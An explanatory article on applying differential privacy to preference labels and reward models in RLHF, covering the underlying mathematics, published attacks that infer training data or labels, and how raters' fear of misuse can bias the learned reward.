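# Differential privacy for preference labels and reward models in RLHF

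## What are preference labels and reward models, and what does differential privacy guarantee?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A preference label records that choice as a single bit. The developer fits a reward model to many such labels so that it can give any answer a numerical score, then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. The people who give the labels are called raters, whether they are paid annotators or users of the product.

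A preference label can be sensitive even if it is only one bit, because a choice between two answers about abortion or a drug's side effects may reveal an opinion or an illness. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one such choice can influence what a developer releases, and so how much an outsider can learn about that choice. It relies on added randomness, which reduces accuracy. But people who fear how others might use their answers have a reason to hide their real preferences. If DP leads them to answer honestly, their labels could be more useful despite the noise.

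### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a town should raise its property tax to pay for a new school. The model writes answer A, which argues for the tax, and answer B, which argues against it. Each rater picks the answer they prefer, and 80% pick A.

The standard recipe for using such choices has three steps and goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developer begins with a base model that only continues text, and trains it on well-written questions and answers until it responds to a question instead of rambling on from it. Then comes the collection of preference labels and the training of the reward model on them. In the last step the language model writes a batch of answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning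 algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some accounts, such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treat the collection of labels as a stage of its own and so arrive at four.)

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the first step, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Lambert notes that developers commonly make a single pass through the labels, because more passes lead to overfitting. Theoretical work often uses a simpler model. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) keeps everything below the last layer fixed, so an answer's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, and training means estimating the *d* weights. The estimation error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

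After a model's initial training, developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, in addition to RLHF. They use preference labels for tasks where no such check exists, such as answering whether to raise a property tax.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from picks to scores, the trainer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

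P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward. When 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Only the gap is meaningful, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit the raters' preferences exactly as well as rewards of 11.39 and 10.

The trainer finds the rewards by minimizing a log-loss. For each label the loss is −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Suppose the trainer has 100 labels on the tax question, 80 for A and 20 for B. With no gap between the rewards, the average loss is 0.69. At a gap of 1.39 it falls to its minimum of 0.50, because the predicted share of raters preferring A then matches the observed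 80%. At a gap of 3, which predicts that 95% of raters prefer A, the loss rises to 0.65 because the 20 labels for B are heavily penalized. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on another family of generative models that uses the same loss, states that minimizing the log-loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to those in the human data.

So the reward model reproduces whatever shares the labels contain. If some raters prefer A but report B, the loss cannot correct for it. It also cannot distinguish a population in which four people in five firmly favour the tax from one in which everybody wavers and picks A four times out of five. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as approximating preference probabilities for the whole population, pooled over individual raters.

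The final training step then uses this gap. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the solution, in which the new probability of an answer is its old probability times e^(eta × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Eta is large when the penalty is weak. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, then at eta = 1 the trained model favours A by 4 to 1, the same odds as among the raters. At eta = 3 it favours A by 4³, or 64, to 1. The same arithmetic applies to errors in the reward, and *AI Alignment From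 Social Choice Perspectives* warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during this step.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives an expression that compares the answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the original model. DPO puts this expression into the same log-loss.

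### The definition of differential privacy

Suppose a developer publishes only the number of raters, out of 100, who chose A, and that number is 80. Someone who already knows 99 of the labels can work out the last one by subtraction. Every deterministic procedure whose output depends on the labels has this problem, because there is some dataset in which changing a single label changes the output, and someone who knows the other labels can then infer that one. The developer therefore has to add randomness, and needs a standard for how much is enough.

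Let M be the randomized procedure, which may be a noisy count or the entire training of a reward model. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one protected item. M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + delta.

D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. (The protected item may be one label or everything a rater contributed, and the noise may enter before or after the trainer receives the labels. These choices change what the guarantee is worth.)

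The developer can add Laplace noise to the count. The probability density of this noise falls by a factor of e for every 1/epsilon units of distance from zero. Changing one label moves the true count by one, from 80 to 79, which changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^epsilon. This satisfies the definition with delta = 0. For epsilon = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the developer would typically publish a figure between 78 and 82.

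What does a factor of e^epsilon mean to the person whose label it is? Imagine a guesser who knows every other label in the dataset and wants to find out the last one. By Bayes' rule, the guesser's odds after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. With delta at zero that ratio cannot exceed e^epsilon, and so

odds after ≤ e^epsilon × odds before.

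At epsilon = 1, even odds can move to 2.72 to 1 at most, a probability of 73%. They can also fall as low as 27%. If the guesser starts from the knowledge that 80% of raters prefer A, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and the output can push the guess up to 92% or down to 60%. Larger values of epsilon weaken the protection quickly:

| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
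|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% | 94% |

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted, a blogger on privacy research, uses the bottom right-hand figure to show how quickly the risk becomes alarming as epsilon rises. At epsilon = 5, a faint suspicion can turn into near certainty. These figures are upper bounds, and many outputs will move the guess much less. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* gives a precise version of the guarantee against a guesser with arbitrary side information, and shows that it also holds when delta is above zero.

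The definition includes delta because some convenient kinds of noise, especially Gaussian noise, occasionally produce an output that exceeds any fixed bound on the ratio. *The privacy loss random variable* explains that delta depends on both the probability of such outputs and how far each one exceeds the bound, so the common description of delta as the probability that something goes wrong is only approximate. In its example, which adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 3 to a count, the chance of exceeding the bound for epsilon = ln 3 is about 5.4%, but the exact delta is about 1.1% because most of those outputs exceed the bound only slightly.

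Even a delta of 1.1% would be far too large for real data. A procedure that picked one of *n* raters at random and published that person's name and label would satisfy the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 1/*n*. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, delta should therefore be far below 1/100,000.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. NIST's guidelines are meant to help organizations judge vendors' claims. In RLHF, a rater can learn little from a claim of "epsilon = 1" unless the developer also states delta and what item is protected.

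### Post-processing and composition

Two properties of the definition matter a good deal in RLHF, because training has several stages and developers repeat it.

Nothing anyone does with a private output can weaken its guarantee, provided they do not go back to the protected data. This property is called post-processing. Say a developer trains a reward model on the tax labels with epsilon = 1 and then uses it to train a language model. The language model has the same guarantee, since the labels influence it only through the reward model. Cho and Sun's method relies on this property. They add noise only during reward learning, and then either compute the new answer probabilities from the formula above or, where that is infeasible, have the original language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest private score. It is easy to go back to the protected data by accident. A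 developer who compares five candidate language models against the raw labels and releases the best has used the labels a second time.

Composition covers such repeated use. If a developer trains two reward models on the same labels, each with epsilon = 1 and fresh noise, releasing both gives epsilon = 2. Because the two sets of noise are independent, the probability ratios multiply, and e × e = e². A guesser who starts at even odds can now reach at most 88% confidence, compared with 73% after a single release. Deltas also add up. Simple addition overstates the privacy loss when there are many steps. More refined accounting methods give smaller totals, but the total still grows with each use of the data.

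### What it leaves unprotected

Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrates its limits with an example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. The finding harms her, but it would have done so even if her data had not been in the study.

Preferences work the same way. Suppose a guesser knows nothing about opinion in the town and starts at even odds on whether a certain resident favours the tax. The guesser then learns from the reward model that raters there prefer A by 4 to 1, and raises the probability to 80%. This exceeds the 73% limit for epsilon = 1 but doesn't violate the guarantee, because that limit applies to a guesser who already knows all the other labels and can learn only from the last one. Here the guesser has learned about the town, and would have reached almost the same conclusion if the resident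 had never rated anything. Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part, but it does not prevent someone from using a pattern in the population to infer things about a person who fits it. A reward model must capture such patterns to be useful for training.

This distinction should matter to a rater deciding whether to answer honestly. Her own label hardly changes what anyone can infer about her, although the labels of people like her may change it a lot.

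### Bias and variance

An estimate can miss the truth because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many repetitions of the data collection. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

Variance shrinks as labels are added. With 100 honest labels on the tax question, the share who prefer A has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around the true 80%. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.4 points. The error in a reward model shrinks similarly. Chowdhury and colleagues take as their starting point that, without privacy, the squared error in *d* reward weights is of order *d*/*n* for *n* labels, so doubling the labels roughly halves it.

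Collecting more labels does not reduce bias. Suppose one in eight of the raters who prefer A reports B, for whatever reason. The share for A then settles at 70% instead of 80%, and the learned reward gap settles at ln(7/3), or 0.85, instead of the true 1.39. The typical error in the share is about 11 points with 100 labels and 10 points with 10,000. A million more labels would leave the error at 10 points while making the trainer more confident in the wrong estimate.

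Adding the earlier Laplace noise to the honest count raises the typical error from 4 points to 4.2 at 100 labels. At 10,000 labels, the increase is too small to show after rounding. A single count needs about the least noise of any case, and training a reward model with many weights takes far more. Noise that averages zero adds variance but no bias, at least in an estimate this simple.

Many private training methods also cap each example's influence on the reward model, so that a known amount of noise is enough to hide it. Cho and Sun point out that this step, called clipping, generally introduces bias because it distorts the examples with the largest influence and leaves the others alone. They argue that this happens less when the developer trains only the last layer of a reward model than when training a language model directly, since each example's influence in the reward model has a natural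 upper limit.

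## What can leak, and which form of privacy protects against it?

A differential privacy guarantee covers only outputs produced after noise is added. Anyone who has access to the data before then can read it, so whether the guarantee helps a rater depends on whom she is worried about.

Suppose a labeller prefers the answer in favour of a school tax and does not want her neighbours to find out. The developer's staff could read her label, a court could force the developer to hand it over, or a thief could copy the database. An outsider without access to the database could also try to infer her choice from the model the developer releases.

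When a raw label is stored beside a rater's name or account number, anyone who is given the file or steals it can see her choice. (Chowdhury and colleagues mention reported privacy breaches since ChatGPT's launch, some involving human labelers, but describe none of them.) It is harder to picture how someone could infer her label from a released model, because the label is one bit among perhaps a hundred thousand and the model never outputs it. Several research groups have tested how much an outsider can infer.

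### What outsiders can recover from a trained model

Some attacks recover the text of a training example. Membership inference attacks reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Learning which answer a rater preferred is a third kind of leak, and only one of the experiments below measures it directly.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model reproduces text from its training data. They had one language model write 6,554 Python programs and used these at different stages of training a second model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano-1. Then they gave the trained model the beginning of a program and checked whether its continuation closely matched the original. To exclude lucky guesses, they didn't count programs that a control model could also complete this closely without having seen them.

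A language model fine-tuned directly on about 3,500 of the programs memorized 17.6% of them. When the same programs were used only to train the reward model, the language model trained against that reward model memorized 0.9%. Some of the other programs had been planted with invented file paths containing people's names. The directly fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, and the model trained through the reward model never did. The proposed explanation is that a reward carries very little information about the text behind it.

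Methods that skip the reward model lose this buffer. Pappu and colleagues tested IPO, a close relative of DPO, on two Gemma models, which memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs. The RLHF result came from a different model, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. For the planted file paths, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.6% for IPO and zero for RLHF. The buffer also does little to protect text that enters training earlier. Of 319 programs that the model had memorized during ordinary fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorized after reinforcement learning.

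Pappu and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore use sensitive data in reward modelling at low risk. Their experiment supports this for the text but doesn't show that the labels are safe, because a reward model can reveal which of two answers someone preferred without anyone getting a copy of either.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, needed even less to recover text. They prompted an open model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. They then compared the output with the model's published training data, using a second model that scores how similar two passages are in meaning. A million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 contained many near copies of its fine-tuning examples. A search for matching strings of characters would have found at most about a tenth of them.

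Barbero and colleagues also recovered some training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This surprised them because that kind of training rewards correct answers and gives the model no obvious reason to learn the questions. Pappu and colleagues had found that their model memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes. Barbero and colleagues report no comparable rate, so the two findings may not conflict. Their attack depends on controlling the markers around a conversation, which users of closed models normally cannot do. They also targeted OLMo 2's fine-tuning data rather than the 378,000 preference examples used in its training, so their results don't show whether preference labels can leak.

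In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and tries to determine whether it was used in training. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has a prompt, both answers, the label and a copy of the model from before preference training. For each answer, the attacker divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the earlier one. The score is the ratio for the preferred answer minus the ratio for the rejected answer. A high score suggests that training raised the probability of this preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

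Feng and colleagues report the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. They trained Mistral-7B on questions from Stack Exchange, where users' votes determine the preferred answer. The figure was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the last step of RLHF. The PPO model also earned the higher average reward, so in this case lower leakage did not come with lower quality.

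The results were much weaker on film reviews, where the more positive text is always the preferred one. They were 0.56 for Mistral-7B trained with DPO and about 0.5 for two Open-LLaMA models, though 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 model. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so learning individual records would have helped it little. If that is right, idiosyncratic choices on personal questions may leak more than these reviews did, because no simple rule predicts them.

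An attacker who doesn't know the label could adapt this method. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the score, so the attacker would naturally guess the order that makes it positive. Feng and colleagues did not try this, but *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack. The attacker knows the prompt and both answers, compares the scores that the trained model implies for them, and guesses that the rater preferred the answer with the higher score.

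Such guesses will often be right even when nothing has leaked, because people tend to prefer better answers and a good model has learned what those look like. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much preference training improved the guesses on training pairs, and subtracted the improvement on pairs that the model had never seen:

extra advantage = (gain in accuracy on training pairs) − (gain in accuracy on unseen pairs).

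For ordinary DPO, the extra advantage was 9.76 percentage points on dialogues from Anthropic, 7.36 on summaries of Reddit posts and 9.58 on a third dataset of instructions and answers. With four methods that protect the labels at epsilon = 0.5, it was at most 0.87 points.

This is direct evidence that individual labels leak from a model trained with DPO. The leak is moderate, at roughly seven to ten additional correct guesses per hundred training labels, but the attack is crude, and Jiang and colleagues call it a sanity check. A developer can't infer a value of epsilon from the failure of one attack. At epsilon = 0.5, the guarantee allows a guesser who starts at even odds to reach 62%, or 12 points above chance. Ordinary DPO has no guarantee, yet it stayed below 12 points in this test, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Jiang and colleagues ran the test only on DPO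 and its private variants. The results on memorization and membership suggest that the attack would do worse against a model trained through a separate reward model, but that is a guess.

Outsiders may also get access to the reward model's judgements if the developer uses it to pick the best of several answers to each prompt. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) treats this selection as a separate leak, because every answer then depends on the labels used to train the reward model, and an attacker can send as many prompts as the service allows. The paper proposes adding randomness to the selection to bound what anyone can learn about an individual preference from the answers.

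### Where the noise goes in

In the local model of differential privacy, software on the rater's side randomizes each label before the developer receives it. Chowdhury and colleagues apply the definition of differential privacy only to this randomization, comparing the two possible labels instead of two datasets.

The usual method for a single bit is randomized response, which reports the true label with probability e^epsilon / (1 + e^epsilon) and the opposite label otherwise. At epsilon = 1, the report is true 73% of the time. Suppose a court orders the developer to hand over the rater's record on the school tax, and it shows that she chose the answer in favour. A judge who started at even odds can now be 73% sure that she did, and she can truthfully point out that more than one report in four is wrong. A thief who steals the database can learn no more about her choice than the judge can,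 and neither can anyone who studies the reward model, because the guarantee survives post-processing, which includes training on the reports.

In the central model, the developer collects the true labels and adds noise during training. The guarantee protects raters against outsiders who have only the trained model. It does not protect the stored labels, which staff can read and a court can demand. Raters therefore have to trust the developer's intentions, its security and its ability to resist legal pressure.

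A local guarantee implies a central one at the same epsilon, but the reverse does not hold. Developers may still prefer the central model because it needs less noise for the same epsilon.

A method that randomizes labels one at a time can still be central rather than local, because the trainer can do the randomizing. Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO randomizes each label's effect on training separately, and one of the methods they compare it with is randomized response. In both cases the training program reads the true label first, so their threat model is an attacker who sees the trained model and copies saved during training. If the developer deletes the true labels right after randomizing them, someone who steals the data later will get only the noisy ones, but the rater can't check that the deletion happened.

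### What the guarantee protects

The developer also must decide what counts as one item in the definition. Label DP protects a single preference label, so the two datasets being compared differ only in which answer one rater preferred in one comparison. Tuple-level DP protects a whole record, so the datasets may differ in the prompt, both answers and the label of one comparison.

Many raters contribute more than one record. User-level DP lets the two datasets it compares differ in everything one rater contributed. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also defines a label-only version, in which all of one rater's labels may change while the prompts and answers stay fixed.

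The table lists what each guarantee protects, within the limits set by epsilon and delta, depending on who is looking.

| Guarantee | Staff or a court reading stored data | Thief copying stored data | Outsider studying the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local label DP | Each label separately | Each label separately | Each label separately |
| Central label DP | Nothing | Nothing | Each label separately |
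| Central tuple-level DP | Nothing | Nothing | Each record separately, including prompt and answers |
| Central user-level label DP | Nothing | Nothing | All of a rater's labels together |
| Central user-level DP | Nothing | Nothing | Everything a rater contributed |

The table has no row for local tuple-level DP. Software on the rater's side would have to randomize the prompt text as well as the label, but a user who asks a hosted model a question has already sent that text to the developer. Local DP works for preference labels because the developer doesn't need to know any individual label.

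### When the prompt is the secret

Label DP treats prompts and answers as public, which is reasonable for much of the data in RLHF research. In OpenAI's summarization dataset, an example given by Jiang and colleagues, the prompt is a public Reddit post, a language model wrote the candidate summaries, and a paid annotator contributed only the choice of the better one. Adding noise to hide the post would make the model less accurate without protecting anyone.

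Chat product users are in a different situation, which Cho and Sun illustrate with an invented message from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, diagnosed two years earlier with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The engineer has tremors and trouble sleeping, and a neurologist has suggested replacing the drug Azilect with a dopamine agonist. The engineer has read that such drugs can cause impulse-control problems and asks how often the switch succeeds. One of the two answers discusses the switch and its risks, while the other mostly refers the engineer back to the neurologist.

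The preference label reveals at most whether this person prefers direct information to a referral. The diagnosis is in the prompt, which doesn't name the engineer, but few people share that combination of age, job, region and illness, so a colleague might recognize them. Label DP doesn't protect the prompt at any epsilon, because its definition only compares datasets with identical prompts and answers. Even at epsilon = 0 and delta = 0, a developer could publish every prompt and answer in full without violating it.

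Label DP also leaves the text of the answers unprotected during training. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers, which reveals the labels because the model sees only the winners. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning on both answers equally. This step uses none of the label-DP privacy budget, because the result would be the same if the rater had chosen the other answer. But it is still ordinary fine-tuning on text, the kind of training from which Barbero and colleagues recovered near copies of training text. In Cho and Sun's example, one of the answers repeats the user's age group, diagnosis and current drug. A model that memorized that answer could reveal these details and still satisfy label DP.

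Cho and Sun conclude that label DP suits paid annotators and that users need tuple-level DP. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the preference alone is not enough when prompts or answers are sensitive. A developer that collects labels from both annotators and users may therefore need two different guarantees, or have to apply the stricter one to everybody and lose more accuracy. Readers of a claim about "private RLHF" should check which group the labels came from.

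### A hundred labels from one person

Local label DP limits what staff, courts, thieves and outsiders can learn from any one label, but it can still fail badly to protect a rater who gives many labels.

Suppose a rater who supports higher taxes compares 100 pairs of answers about local taxes. In every pair, one answer favours higher taxes, and she picks it. Her browser applies randomized response to each label at epsilon = 1. On average, 73 of the 100 reports will then favour higher taxes, with a standard deviation of 4.4. For a rater who always picked the other side, the average would be 27. Anyone who can see which reports are hers can infer her view by checking whether more than half favour higher taxes, and will be wrong less than once in a million times.

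The guess improves quickly with the number of reports. A single report is right 73% of the time, the majority of five 88%, and the majority of 25 more than 99%.

None of this violates the guarantee. Each report multiplies or divides a guesser's odds by e, as epsilon = 1 allows. With 73 reports on one side and 27 on the other, the odds grow by a factor of e^46, or about 10^20. Under composition, the epsilons of the 100 reports add up to 100, so the guarantee for the rater's overall opinion only limits the change in odds to a factor of e^100, which is too high to provide any protection.

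Real choices are less consistent, but this protects her only slightly. If only 80% of her true labels match her opinion, about 64 of the 100 reports will still match it on average. Someone who guesses her opinion from the majority of reports will be wrong about once in 500 times.

Central label DP has the same weakness. Suppose the developer publishes the noisy count of labels in favour of the tax, as in the earlier example at epsilon = 1. If this rater supplied 100 of those labels, her opinion moves the true count by 100, and noise of one or two units is too small to hide that from an outsider who knows everybody else's labels. Her influence would be harder to trace in a reward model, but central label DP does not guarantee this.

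Zhang and colleagues give the example of investment advisers, whose labels on a model's recommendations may reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. An adviser might rate hundreds of recommendations. A single choice of a bond over a share reveals very little, so she would want to hide the pattern across all her choices. For such a rater, epsilon per label is close to meaningless without the number of labels she will give.

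The simplest fix is to divide epsilon by the number of labels each rater contributes. To keep the total at 1 over 100 labels, each label gets epsilon = 0.01, and randomized response then reports the truth 50.25% of the time. Counting a rater's reports now reveals her opinion correctly only about 52% of the time, but the labels the developer receives are almost random. Zhang and colleagues show that with this method the error bound for the reward weights rises as each rater contributes more labels, even though more data should reduce it.

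A developer can also cap the number of labels it accepts from each person. With five labels at epsilon = 1, the total epsilon is 5, which in the worst case still lets a 10% suspicion rise to 94%. The third option is to collect the true labels and limit each rater's combined influence during training, as Zhang and colleagues do. This makes better use of raters who give many labels, but it is a central method, so raters again have to trust the developer with their true choices.

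## How does fear of misuse change the preferences people report?

A rater who doesn't trust the developer with her true choices can hide them in several ways. Suppose a resident of the town prefers answer A, which argues for the school tax, and worries about who might find out. She can pick B, or close the page without choosing. She can avoid asking the model about taxes, so that it never shows her the two answers. She can also refuse to let the developer train on her conversations, or not use the product at all.

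Picking B adds a false label to the data, and the other three leave out a true one. All four can cause fear-driven bias, which is systematic error in the labels that occurs when raters hide or withhold preferences they fear will be misused.

### Whom raters fear

The safe answer depends on who might see it. In a town where four in five people favour the tax, a supporter has little to fear from her neighbours. But if she works for the town's largest employer, which is campaigning against the tax, she may pick B in case the company sees her answer.

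Paid annotators have to consider their employer in every comparison. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or contractors. An annotator who suspects that her reviewers favour cautious answers may pick the cautious one even if she prefers the other. A user who fears her government can avoid asking a chatbot about politics, but an annotator can't easily skip a comparison because labelling it is her job.

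Other people fear the company that collects the data. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, about half of whom said they never use a chatbot. Of these non-users, 79% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a reason, and 54% called it a major one. Only 14% said they thought others would judge them for using one. These figures don't show how many people avoid chatbots out of fear, because respondents could give several reasons and 83% also said they weren't interested. The question about judgement concerned the use of chatbots, so it is weak evidence of whether people fear that others will learn their opinions.

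Raters can also misreport when they don't fear misuse. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that standard reward learning gives raters an incentive to misstate their preferences to influence the model, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies how to remove that incentive. A resident who wants the model to promote the tax might exaggerate her support, and privacy would give her no reason to stop.

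### Evidence from surveys and web traffic

*Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review by Tourangeau and Yan, concludes that misreporting about topics such as illicit drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour is quite common. The amount depends on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. The second factor matters most for reward models, because if only people on one side of a question have something to hide, their false answers all shift the result in the same direction.

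Researchers can measure misreporting directly only if they know the true answers. *What leads to measurement errors?* compares answers in three large US household surveys with New York State's own records of who received food stamps or public assistance. A mismatch doesn't necessarily come from fear, since people also forget payments or confuse programmes. Such a comparison isn't possible for preference labels, because there is no independent record of which answer a rater really preferred.

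Studies of web traffic show what people avoid when they learn they may be watched. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how the US National Security Agency monitored people online. Penney's *Chilling Effects* compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics before and after the leaks. According to The Next Web (2016), the study covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security said it tracked on social media, such as "jihad" and "weapons grade". Monthly views rose from 2.2 million to 3 million in the 16 months before the leaks, then fell below 2 million.

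Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic to Wikipedia's terrorism articles fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden revelations, and fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially private. Articles about US security forces lost far fewer readers over the same period, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, which makes it less likely that interest in terrorism faded for other reasons.

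The effect on Google searches was smaller. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries. The Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do When Government Watching* reports a 5% fall in US searches for terms likely to interest the government, such as "dirty bomb". In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker explains that people in the other ten countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms like "eating disorder". An intelligence agency would probably have little interest in those searches, so news of government surveillance may make people warier of being watched in general.

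All of this is evidence of avoidance, as when a user never asks about the tax. We can learn little from it about whether she would pick B if she saw both answers. It also suggests that some groups are more afraid than others. Drawing on a range of studies, the Brennan Center names journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims as groups that substantially changed how they worked and lived because of surveillance.

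### Evidence from chatbots and feedback buttons

Research on chatbots is closer to the case of preference labels, and its results are more mixed. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey of 422 people by Zufferey and colleagues, 277 of whom used chatbots and said how often they shared various kinds of information. They rarely shared their religion, political views or criminal records. People who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing more in most categories, as one would expect if users hold back from companies. But these people may differ from other users in many ways, and some may run their own model because they have something private to discuss.

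In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people in the US talked to a chatbot about loneliness in one session and about hobbies in another. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a stranger who would forget the conversation, and to the rest as a companion who would remember it. When the subject was loneliness, people talking to the forgetful chatbot rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7, against 5.53 for the other group. Their self-rated honesty over both sessions was 6.58 against 6.45, and their replies averaged 84 words against 71, but neither difference was statistically significant. The honesty scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for an effect, and people who concealed something may not admit it on a questionnaire.

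Other studies found that people tell chatbots too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) used chatbots to interview 188 people on a sensitive topic and found that oversharing was a common problem. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* reports a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, in which 32% of AI users said they had told an AI something they kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools, so it has an interest in this result, but some respondents quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) also describe confiding in AI because they feel less judged. Chatbots may reduce people's fear of being judged by others without reducing their fear of the company that runs the chatbot.

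Only two of the studies examine feedback on a model's answers. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who had never sent feedback through the interface, 35% didn't know they could, 27% lacked the time or interest, and 22% were satisfied and saw no need. Privacy was not a listed reason, so at most the five people who answered "other" could have cited it. The respondents were early adopters and do not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, and people who fear data collection may be less likely to answer a survey about their habits.

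In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested a feedback form with 13 eBay customers, who could use a switch to leave out their user ID. Most weren't very concerned about giving feedback under their own ID, and some preferred it because eBay could then contact them. A few doubted that the switch would do anything. Complaints about a shopping assistant are not very sensitive, though, and the participants knew little about what a click might reveal. Only two mentioned that data they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history, might be sent with it. Frik and colleagues also reviewed 32 AI products, most of which did not show who would see the feedback or what data would be sent with it. Some sent the vote before the user had seen any privacy notice.

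There is good evidence that people misreport sensitive facts in surveys and avoid sensitive topics online, but none of these studies measures how often raters pick the answer they like less because they fear misuse. The studies of feedback buttons suggest that this is uncommon for ordinary requests. It could be much more common among paid annotators or on questions about politics and health, but that is an extrapolation from surveys.

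### How concealment changes the learned reward

The effect of a given amount of concealment is easier to establish. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, and let h be the share of those raters who hide it by reporting B. Assume for now that everybody who prefers B says so. The share of labels for A is then

q = p × (1 − h).

Because the log-loss makes the reward model match the reported shares, the learned reward gap is ln(q / (1 − q)).

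Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of raters prefer A and a quarter of those raters hide this by choosing B. Then 60% of the labels favour A, and the learned reward gap is 0.41 instead of the true 1.39. The reward model still ranks A first, but the error grows when the developer uses it to train the language model. With eta = 3, as in the earlier example, honest labels give odds of 64 to 1 for A, so B appears in fewer than 2% of answers. The distorted labels give odds of 3.4 to 1, so B appears in 23%.

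Now suppose only 60% of raters prefer A, and a quarter of those raters again hide it, so 45% of the labels favour A. The true gap is 0.41 and the learned gap is −0.20. The ranking therefore reverses, and the developer trains the language model towards the answer that most raters like less.

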